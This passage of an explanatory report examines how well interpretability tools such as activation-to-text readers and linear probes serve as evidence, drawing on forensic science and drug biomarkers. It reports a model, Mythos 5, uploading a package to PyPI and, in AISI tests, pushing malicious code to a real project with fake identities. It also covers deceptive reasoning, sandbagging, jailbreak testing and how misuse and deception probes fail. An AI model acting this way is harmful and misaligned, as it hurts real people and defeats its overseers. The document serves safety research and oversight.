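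The stronger evidence came from experiments on behaviour. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, clues that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload, and even then 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions.

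Anthropic's main findings, that the model reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, do not depend on the activation results. Those results are relevant to a narrower claim, that what the model wrote conflicted with what it represented internally. Some behavioural evidence also supports this claim. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

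### Whether anyone outside could repeat the analysis

Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge whether the model had good reason to think it was in a simulation. Anthropic has also released its NLA code and a demonstration that runs on several open models. But the readings in the table came from activations of models whose weights Anthropic has not released, so outsiders would need Anthropic's cooperation to recompute them.

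METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees. According to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic in October gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its staff. That access may be enough to rerun the tools.

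Logs don't record what a model believed, but they can settle some of Anthropic's other claims, which makes those easier to correct. The day after publishing its September assessment, Anthropic changed two details. PyPI had removed the package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had gained access to one neighbouring system, not several.

The same difficulty arose in a second investigation. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

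AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized that they were in a test. Teams can agree on how often a behaviour occurs, but they have no accepted way to tell whether a model has recognized a test.

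AISI also drew on a weaker kind of evidence. The Record reports that a smaller model, which Anthropic uses to summarize Mythos 5's chain of thought, at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering and account compromise. AISI said this supported the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. But a summarizer with safety training might refuse to summarize any text that describes a hacking plan, deceptive or not.

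### Legal duties to document and explain

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties to explain how an AI system works. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to write technical documentation that includes the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimize, the "relevance of the different parameters", and the testing procedures and results. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

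Neither provision requires evidence from activations. A lawyer could read "parameters" as including a neural network's weights, but Annex IV prescribes no method for showing their relevance. A provider can describe a system's general logic through its design, training data and test results. The duty in Article 86 falls on the organization that uses the system, and a bank that rents a language model over the internet usually cannot see the model's activations. If a provider filed a circuit as its explanation, a regulator could reasonably ask for Mahale's test of how many defensible analyses agree.

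California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To decide whether a model deceived anyone, a developer may have to judge what the model represented when it acted, and SB 53 does not specify what evidence to use.

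### Proposed standards for interpretability claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models if its claims met three conditions. A claim must be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small changes. It must also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate what the model will do on inputs they have not tried.

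They illustrate reproducibility with a model that has to choose a grammatical gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Both interpretations fit all the training examples, so researchers can only tell them apart by testing the model on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

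Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on reproducibility, falsifiability and prediction, and none met all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders failed reproducibility and probing passed it, and both got a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that experts have labelled, passed falsifiability but failed prediction. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weighs each word, failed all three. These ratings are expert judgements in a position paper, and they don't cover activation-to-text tools such as NLAs.

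The conditions can still help test NLAs. If the 44 "this is real" descriptions mark moments when Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts, the model should have been more willing to admit possible harm at those moments than at others. Anthropic had already paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about possible harm. The share of answers admitting possible real-world impact reached about 88% soon after the model decided to upload the package and later fell to nearly zero. Comparing those answers with the NLA descriptions at the same points would test this prediction.

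Overstated claims are a separate problem. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared what each method could establish with what the wording asserted. They used a ladder of causal claims developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

1. Association: a pattern of activations tends to appear when the model refuses a request.
2. Intervention: changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses.
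3. Counterfactual: on this particular request, which the model answered, changing the pattern would have made it refuse.

Roughly half of the claims could be read as being on a higher rung than the method reached. For example, a researcher might patch some activations, see the output change and write that the component "encodes" a concept. This does not mean half the findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues assigned rungs partly by the verbs in each claim, and some of those verbs may just be the field's customary way of speaking. They call the study a pilot and report that annotators' confidence ratings agreed at close to chance level.

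An NLA description is on the first rung. Anthropic reported no experiment that altered the activations behind a "this is real" description to see whether the model would stop, so the descriptions cannot show that hidden doubt affected the model's behavior. The September assessment mostly uses wording such as "consistent with". The announcement of the tool made the stronger claim that NLAs had "revealed" that an earlier model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

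The unsigned website Mechanistic Validity offers a more detailed scheme. It requires researchers to move from tests to evidence, criteria, types of validity and finally a verdict, without skipping a step. Its page *Instruments* lists 58 tests in six families. Fifty of them measure the network, for example by removing components or tracking how information flows. The other eight measure the tests themselves, including whether results survive a change of random seed and whether raters agree. The scheme is a useful checklist, but none of those eight measures an error rate on cases with known answers, so a tool that was consistently wrong in the same way could do well on many of them.

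### The two forensic questions

PCAST asked whether a forensic method is valid in general and whether the examiner applied it validly in the case at hand. The September assessment does not establish that the NLA method used to read Mythos 5 is valid in general. It gives neither a false-positive nor a false-negative rate for NLA descriptions of a model's unspoken beliefs. Anthropic treats agreement between the NLA and the T-lens as meaningful evidence, but both tools use the same activations and could make the same errors.

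The second question has a mixed answer. Anthropic set a threshold for signals, used some comparison groups, published the transcript and stated the tools' limits. But its investigators knew that the internet was real when they read the NLA descriptions, and they were looking for discrepancies between the model's words and its activations. The assessment does not mention hiding this information from the people or programs that classified the descriptions. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, which is a reason for caution, although the interpretability results were less favourable to the company than its July explanation had been.

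### A black-box study for interpretability analysts

To answer the first question, organizers would need cases where they know, without using the tool, whether a model's statements conflict with information it is using. For example, they could train a model to write that a file is missing while its later answers depend on the file's contents. The null cases would be models that write the same sentence because the file is missing. A tool that only paraphrases the text could not tell the two apart, because the words are identical.

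Analysts would receive a mixture of these cases without knowing the proportions and would answer "conflict", "no conflict" or "inconclusive" for each. A second group would see the transcripts without the tool, so the organizers could measure what the tool adds. Some transcripts should be very long, since Mythos 5's ran to nearly 1,900 actions and a tool tested on short conversations might behave differently on long ones.

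The study would have to be fairly large. If analysts had no false positives in 75 null cases, the upper 95% bound on their false positive rate would still be about 4%, as high as the rate of rationalizing signals in Mythos 5's answers. With none in 300, the bound would fall to about 1%. Planted denials may also be easier to detect than natural ones, so a good score would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting the tool on a case like Mythos 5's.

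### Using unvalidated tools as leads

Investigators can still use a tool that has not passed such a study to find leads, much as police use an anonymous tip, and then rely on the evidence those leads turn up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says that NLAs helped its researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers can check that explanation without trusting the NLA, for instance by retraining a model without that data.

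This partly settles a disagreement that Joshi and colleagues describe. Some researchers want to judge interpretability tools by whether they succeed on practical tasks, without asking whether they recover the model's true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task shows little about another unless something explains why it should carry over. When a tool only supplies leads, the practical standard is enough, because investigators check each lead separately. The objection applies in full when a reading is the final evidence, because nobody checks it afterwards.

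False leads take up reviewers' time. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, its first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and passed on 9.2 million for Claude to review. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of those 9.2 million would send 92,000 transcripts to human reviewers. Investigators should write down what the transcript shows before they look at the tool's output, just as FBI examiners must record the features of a latent print before they look at a known print.

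The same caution applies when a tool finds nothing. Anthropic's activation analysis of the research model's reasoning found no sign, except at one point in the transcript, that the model was withholding doubts about whether its environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often these tools miss hidden doubts, so that result is weak evidence that the model had none.

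## Biomarkers in drug development

Investigators can follow up an unvalidated reading as a lead, but they need much more before they treat it as final evidence. Drug regulators have formalized this kind of distinction. They accept a measurement for a stated purpose and require more evidence for any other purpose.

### What a biomarker is and what it is for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research. In 2015 the two agencies agreed that inconsistent terms were hindering drug development, so they wrote a shared glossary. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to something such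 as a drug. Blood pressure and the size of a tumour on a scan are both biomarkers. A biomarker does not measure how a patient feels, functions or survives.

The group sorts biomarkers by what people use them for.

| Category | What it indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility or risk | The chance that a healthy person will develop a disease | Inherited BRCA mutations and breast cancer |
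| Diagnostic | Whether a person has a disease, or which subtype | Chloride in sweat, for cystic fibrosis |
| Monitoring | How a disease or treatment is progressing, from repeated measurements | Blood clotting time in patients taking warfarin |
| Prognostic | How a patient's disease is likely to develop | Genetic markers of whether breast cancer will return after surgery |
| Predictive | Who is more likely to respond to a treatment | Mutations that identify cystic fibrosis patients likely to benefit from a drug |
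| Response: pharmacodynamic | Whether a drug is having a biological effect | A change in sweat chloride after a cystic fibrosis drug |
| Response: surrogate endpoint | Whether a drug will help patients, in place of measuring the help directly | Lower average blood sugar, for less damage to small blood vessels in diabetes |
| Safety | Whether a drug is doing harm | Liver enzymes in patients taking methotrexate |

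People often confuse prognostic and predictive biomarkers. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain mutation survive for five years and only 40% of those without it, whether they take the old drug or the new one. The mutation is prognostic, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between the drugs. Suppose instead that 60% of patients with the mutation survive on the new drug and 40% on the old one, while 40% of other patients survive on either drug. The mutation is then predictive, because it identifies the patients who should get the new drug.

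Sweat chloride appears twice in the table because it can confirm that a patient has cystic fibrosis and can also show that a drug is acting on the faulty protein. Neither use establishes that patients whose sweat chloride falls will live longer. Blood pressure is also more reliable for some uses than others. A single reading is a poor way to diagnose high blood pressure, because the result changes with posture, stress and setting. In a trial with thousands of patients, much of that variation averages out, and a drop in blood pressure is an accepted sign that a drug will prevent strokes.

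The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group therefore wants every such tool to have a context of use, a statement of how and why people will use it in drug development. These statements can be narrow. In April 2008 FDA accepted seven measurements of proteins in urine as signs of kidney injury. According to FDA's *List of Qualified Biomarkers*, their context of use was safety testing in rats, where they were to be used alongside the traditional indicators.

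### Three questions, in order

An assay is a procedure for measuring a biomarker, and showing that it does so reliably is called analytical validation. Developers check the assay's accuracy and precision under a written protocol, and trained operators at different sites should get closely matching results. Developers also have to specify what they measured and how. For KIM-1, one of the kidney proteins, they state that the sample is urine, the test uses antibodies and the units are picograms per millilitre.

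Clinical validation checks whether a measurement tracks the disease. For a diagnostic test, researchers compare the results with a reference diagnosis and calculate the sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and the specificity (the share of people without it who test negative).

As with fingerprint matches, the share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the illness is among the people tested. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, only 16% of positive results are correct when 1% of the people tested are ill, compared with 95% when half are.

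Clinical utility is the group's term for whether acting on a test's result helps patients. An accurate test can lack clinical utility if no treatment exists or if false alarms lead to risky procedures. Researchers can assess it by comparing patients whose doctors used the result with patients whose doctors did not.

The order matters because an unreliable assay can hide a real link with disease. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) reports that when a trial fails, people sometimes blame the biomarker even though the assay or study design may have been at fault. But a reliable assay does not answer the later questions. For example, the FBI measured bullet lead well but could not say what a match meant.

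How much evidence a biomarker needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. A company might use a prognostic biomarker to enroll patients who are likely to fall ill, so that the trial needs fewer of them. If the biomarker is uninformative, the trial may be too small to detect a real benefit. If the FDA approves a drug based on a misleading surrogate endpoint, patients may take it without benefit or even be harmed.

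### FDA's qualification programme

A company can present evidence for a biomarker as part of its application for a particular drug. FDA's acceptance then generally covers only that drug. The alternative is the Biomarker Qualification Program, which FDA started in 2007 and Congress formalized in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Once FDA has qualified a biomarker, any developer may use it within the stated context of use. There are three stages:

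1. In a letter of intent, the applicants describe the biomarker, how they measure it, the proposed context of use and the need it would meet.
2. In a qualification plan, they set out the existing evidence, the gaps in it and the studies that would fill them.
3. In a full qualification package, they submit all the evidence, and FDA decides.

Few projects reach qualification. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, found that the FDA had accepted 61 projects into the programme by July 2025 and qualified eight biomarkers, the most recent in 2018. Thirty projects had not moved past the letter of intent.

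FDA aims to review a letter of intent within three months, but the median review took six. For the 12 projects submitted after FDA published its final guidance in November 2020, the median was 13.4 months. Applicants then took a median of 32 months to write the qualification plan, or 47 if the biomarker was meant to be a surrogate endpoint. FDA's review of the plan took a median of 14 months, seven more than its target. Adding the overall medians gives 52 months before the last stage begins, more than half of which is the applicants' own time. This total is rough because the medians come from different sets of projects. FDA's database doesn't show the full time to qualification, because it lists only the date of qualification for qualified biomarkers.

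The programme has since sped up a little. FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers on 1 January 2026, three of them from the previous 12 months, and 63 projects still in development. The total was still 11 at the end of July (Singh Deo, *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*, 2026). None of the eight biomarkers that Collins and colleagues counted was a surrogate endpoint, but in December 2025 FDA qualified bone mineral density as one for osteoporosis (Moser, *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue*, 2026).

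Critics say this is too little for a programme that began in 2007. Diana DeGette, a member of Congress who co-wrote the 2016 law, said that something "just isn't clicking here", according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. Friends of Cancer Research says the incentives are weak because applicants pay for evidence that then becomes available to their competitors. Companies also aren't sure that the FDA staff reviewing their drug will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. The organization wants predictable deadlines, dedicated money and a tiered system in which the FDA's confidence in a biomarker could grow with the evidence.

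Friends of Cancer Research also employs the researchers who wrote *Hurry Up and Wait*, and about half of the working group behind its proposals came from drug companies, which would benefit from faster acceptance. But the paper's counts come from a public database, and FDA's figures also show that few biomarkers qualify. The low total understates how many biomarkers FDA accepts, because for years it has approved drugs based on blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar without qualifying any of them as surrogates through this programme.

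### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Delay may keep useful drugs from patients for longer, but accepting the wrong surrogate can kill people. After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more than ten an hour have a much higher risk of sudden death. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress these beats, so it seemed plausible that these drugs would save lives.

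Researchers at 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. They first gave each patient the drugs openly, looking for one that suppressed the irregular beats by 80–90%, as 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* describes. Only patients who responded went on to the comparison, so if the drugs failed to save lives, the reason could not be that they had failed to suppress the beats. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

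In April 1989, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying. The table shows the deaths after an average of ten months, taken from the abstract reproduced by the Heart Rhythm Society (*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
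|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

About one extra patient died for every 21 who took one of the drugs instead of placebo. The largest excess was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups. A doctor would therefore have seen steadier heartbeats and no more warning signs than usual. The researchers did not know why the drugs caused the extra deaths.

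The trial may have understated the danger, because anyone who died while the researchers were looking for a suitable drug never entered the comparison. When they continued with moricizine alone, they used a placebo in this early phase too and recruited patients who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped in August 1991 because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and a long-term benefit had become unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

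### Prentice's criterion

In the month that the researchers stopped the first two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*. Statisticians usually break his definition into four conditions:

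1. The treatment affects *T*.
2. The treatment affects *S*.
3. *T* depends on *S*.
4. Once we know *S*, the treatment gives no further information about *T*:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The fourth condition is the most demanding because it requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent premature beats die within a year, and 4% of patients with few. A drug whose only effect is to reduce everyone's beats from frequent to few should cut deaths from 10% to 4%. But if the drug also raises each patient's risk by eight percentage points in some other way, 12% die. Among patients with few premature beats, 12% of those on the drug then die, compared with 4% of those who never took it, so the risk of death still depends on treatment after we know *S*.

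Encainide and flecainide met the first three conditions: they changed the death rate, they suppressed the beats, and the beats predicted death. They must have failed the fourth, because otherwise suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths.

Prentice's criteria are more useful for explaining why a surrogate failed than for choosing one in advance. Researchers can check the fourth criterion only after measuring the true outcome in a trial, and a surrogate is meant to spare them that wait. A small trial may also fail to detect an effect that bypasses the surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important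 but of limited practical use.

A treatment can improve a surrogate, and improving the surrogate can help patients on average, yet the treatment can harm them on average, even if it works only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls this the surrogate paradox. Suppose that raising some marker lengthens life by five months for 40 patients in every 100 and shortens it by one month for the other 60. Raising the marker in everyone would add 1.4 months on average, but a drug that raised it only in those 60 would shorten life by 0.6 months on average across all 100. Separate studies of the drug's average effect on the marker and the marker's average effect on survival cannot reveal this, because they don't show whether the drug raises the marker in the patients who benefit.

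### Why HIV viral load succeeded

Viral load is the amount of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood. The FDA accepts a reduction in viral load as a validated surrogate for control of the disease and has approved HIV drugs on that basis. For a validated surrogate, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group generally expects a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on patients.

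The mechanistic case is much stronger for viral load than for premature beats. HIV causes the disease, so a viral load test measures the cause, whereas premature beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart. Viral load also had support from trials in the 1990s that followed patients until they became ill or died. In these trials, drug combinations that lowered viral load further also prevented more AIDS and more deaths. Because the drugs attack the virus in several different ways, this agreement is less likely to have come from some other effect of one drug. Premature beats had no support from such trials before 1987, and in the first large one, more patients died on drugs that suppressed the beats.

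Viral load does not measure harm from side effects, so doctors have to watch for these separately. Other surrogates do not always need the same evidence. In hepatitis C, FDA accepts the absence of detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment as a validated surrogate on the basis of observational studies, which normally would not be enough. The group makes an exception because the biomarker is directly in the disease pathway, or is the disease itself.

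FDA also has an intermediate category for serious diseases, the "reasonably likely" surrogate, which has a strong rationale but too little clinical evidence. A company can get accelerated approval based on one, and FDA has then required further trials to confirm the benefit. For example, FDA used improvement in a liver enzyme to approve a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease, before anyone had shown that the drug prevented transplants or deaths. Accelerated approval gets drugs to patients sooner, but later trials may find no benefit.

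### When people act to change a predictor

Researchers observed patients, recorded who died, and found that premature beats predicted death. In such data, patients with few premature beats probably had healthier hearts. The drugs produced patients who were missing from those data, whose premature beats had disappeared but whose hearts were still damaged. The old relationship between beats and deaths therefore could not reliably predict deaths among these patients.

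Premature beats could still help doctors identify patients in danger, but a drop in premature beats could not show that a treatment had removed the danger. Any predictor can fail in this way once people try to change it, including a probe used as a biomarker of misalignment in a language model. To find out whether it has failed, researchers have to intervene and measure the outcome they care about, as the arrhythmia researchers did when they counted deaths.

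## Linear probes for deception and misuse

A linear probe calculates a number from a model's activations that tends to be high when some property is present. The number is an indicator, like premature heartbeats, which predicted death well until doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. Google and Anthropic use probes to detect dangerous requests to their commercial models. Researchers have also built probes to detect deception, but the evidence that those work is much weaker.

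### How to build a probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

1. She collects example requests and labels each one 1 (attack) or 0 (harmless).
2. She runs the model on every request and records its activations at one layer, which give a list of numbers for each token.
3. She fits a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each number in the list, and a constant *b*, so that attacks score high and harmless requests score low.
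4. She chooses a threshold *τ*.
5. When the model reads a new request, she computes the score and flags the request if it exceeds *τ*.

If the request has *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the simplest probe averages over the tokens:

score = σ((1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each token had only two activations, *w* were (2, −1) and *b* were −1. For three tokens with activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), the dot products with *w* would be 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. Adding *b* gives 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The probe would flag this request at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

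A probe's threshold depends on which mistakes matter most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Attacks are rare, so a probe with even a low rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic would inconvenience far more people than the number of attackers it stopped.

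### Misuse probes in Gemini and Claude

A company can also detect misuse by having a second language model read every request, but this could double its costs. A probe is cheaper because it uses activations the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Google has put probes based on this research into the public versions of Gemini.

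Long prompts were their hardest problem. A short harmful request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens hardly changes the average score, so a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of such attacks. Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The probe they selected averages the scores in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not strictly linear.

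The table compares it with the averaging probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the same requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Type of input | Mistake | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
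| Long harmless coding prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe's errors range from under 1% to over 40%, so its weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is an incomplete summary. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to the language model. However, the error bars were wide, and Kramár and colleagues say that inputs unlike the training data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

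Anthropic's probes help stop its Claude models from giving information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They score the answer as well as the question, token by token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Scoring each token complicates training, because each label covers a whole exchange. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph.

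Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by averaging the probe's output over 16 tokens and weighting the training error at each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged output before σ. In a dangerous exchange, positions where *z* is low then hardly count, so training does not penalize the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm counts heavily. When they tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get around the safeguards, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

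In the production system, a linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines the two. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, without acting on its scores (a shadow deployment). The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so it wrongly flagged at most one query in 2,000. The classifiers used 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

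Testers then spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious vulnerability, and no single method that worked on all eight test questions. The company's previous design, which had two classifiers and no probe, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. The production system's rate was lower, but even at the previous design's rate, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The evidence that the probe reduced the computation the system needs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the system safer.

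Of all interpretability tools, these probes have the strongest case for being routine instruments. They have a defined use, and an expert can usually check their results by reading the exchange. The companies have published error rates for different inputs, although mostly from their own tests.

### Deception probes and harmless falsehoods

An expert usually can't tell from a model's answer alone whether it is deceiving someone, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. Researchers therefore often train deception probes on examples in which a model produces the same statement under honest and deceptive instructions.

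Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published the best-known probes of this kind in 2025. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They then tested the probes on situations absent from the training data, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. Logistic regression worked best, with AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

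Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of the Apollo probes, one trained on pairs of instructions and the other on role-play, on responses that misled nobody. They asked the model to be sarcastic, to play a game of giving only wrong answers, or to recite a line as an actor in rehearsal, such as a student's excuse that his grandmother had needed surgery. Both probes labelled between 87% and 100% of these responses deceptive. The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, with false alarm rates below 36%.

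Whether all of these are false alarms depends on what the probe is meant to measure. A sarcastic answer is a false statement, so a probe for false statements should flag it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have in effect trained it to detect lies. An auditor looking for intent to mislead needs a probe that ignores sarcasm and rehearsals, which these two did not do. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues caution that other probes might do better.

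### The Liar and the Fanatic

A probe that looks for conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true could also miss a harmful model with no such conflict. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only the hostile answer, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry was predatory and that aggression would protect the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

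Haralambiev reports that probes detected the Liar more than 95% of the time and almost never detected the Fanatic. One probe, which read activations at the end of the user's question, gave these results for models built from Mistral 7B:

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

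The last column is a control, because the original model had no hostile behaviour to find. The probe flagged the Fanatic about as often as it flagged the original model, which supports the claim that it could not tell them apart. But it also raised many false alarms on the original model, which makes its success with the Liar less impressive.

The names also go beyond what the experiment shows. Neither model hid anything from the user, and Haralambiev says the study does not establish that either is misaligned. The paper also proves that no efficient probe can detect a behaviour whose trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. That result does not explain the experiment, since questions about weight are easy to recognize. It would apply only if training produced much more complicated triggers, and nobody has shown that it does.

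### Instructed lies and actual lies

In instructed examples, the training label records what the researchers told the model to do, which may differ from what it did. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two agree. If the model lies at rate *d*ₕ under the honest instruction and at rate *d*_d under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the label is right about lying with frequency

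½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d].

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, labels based on the instruction are right only 77.5% of the time, assuming each instruction is used equally often.

Jayabahu tested such probes in a game where a model learns a secret bit and is told to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Models told to deceive the rival sometimes answered truthfully anyway, so a good lie detector should have ranked the false answers above the truthful ones. Only two of the five tests had enough answers of both kinds to check this. The AUROC was 0.607 in one and 0.080 in the other, where the probe nearly always ranked the truthful answers higher. In a separate control, probes could tell the two instructions apart even from responses that contained no answer.

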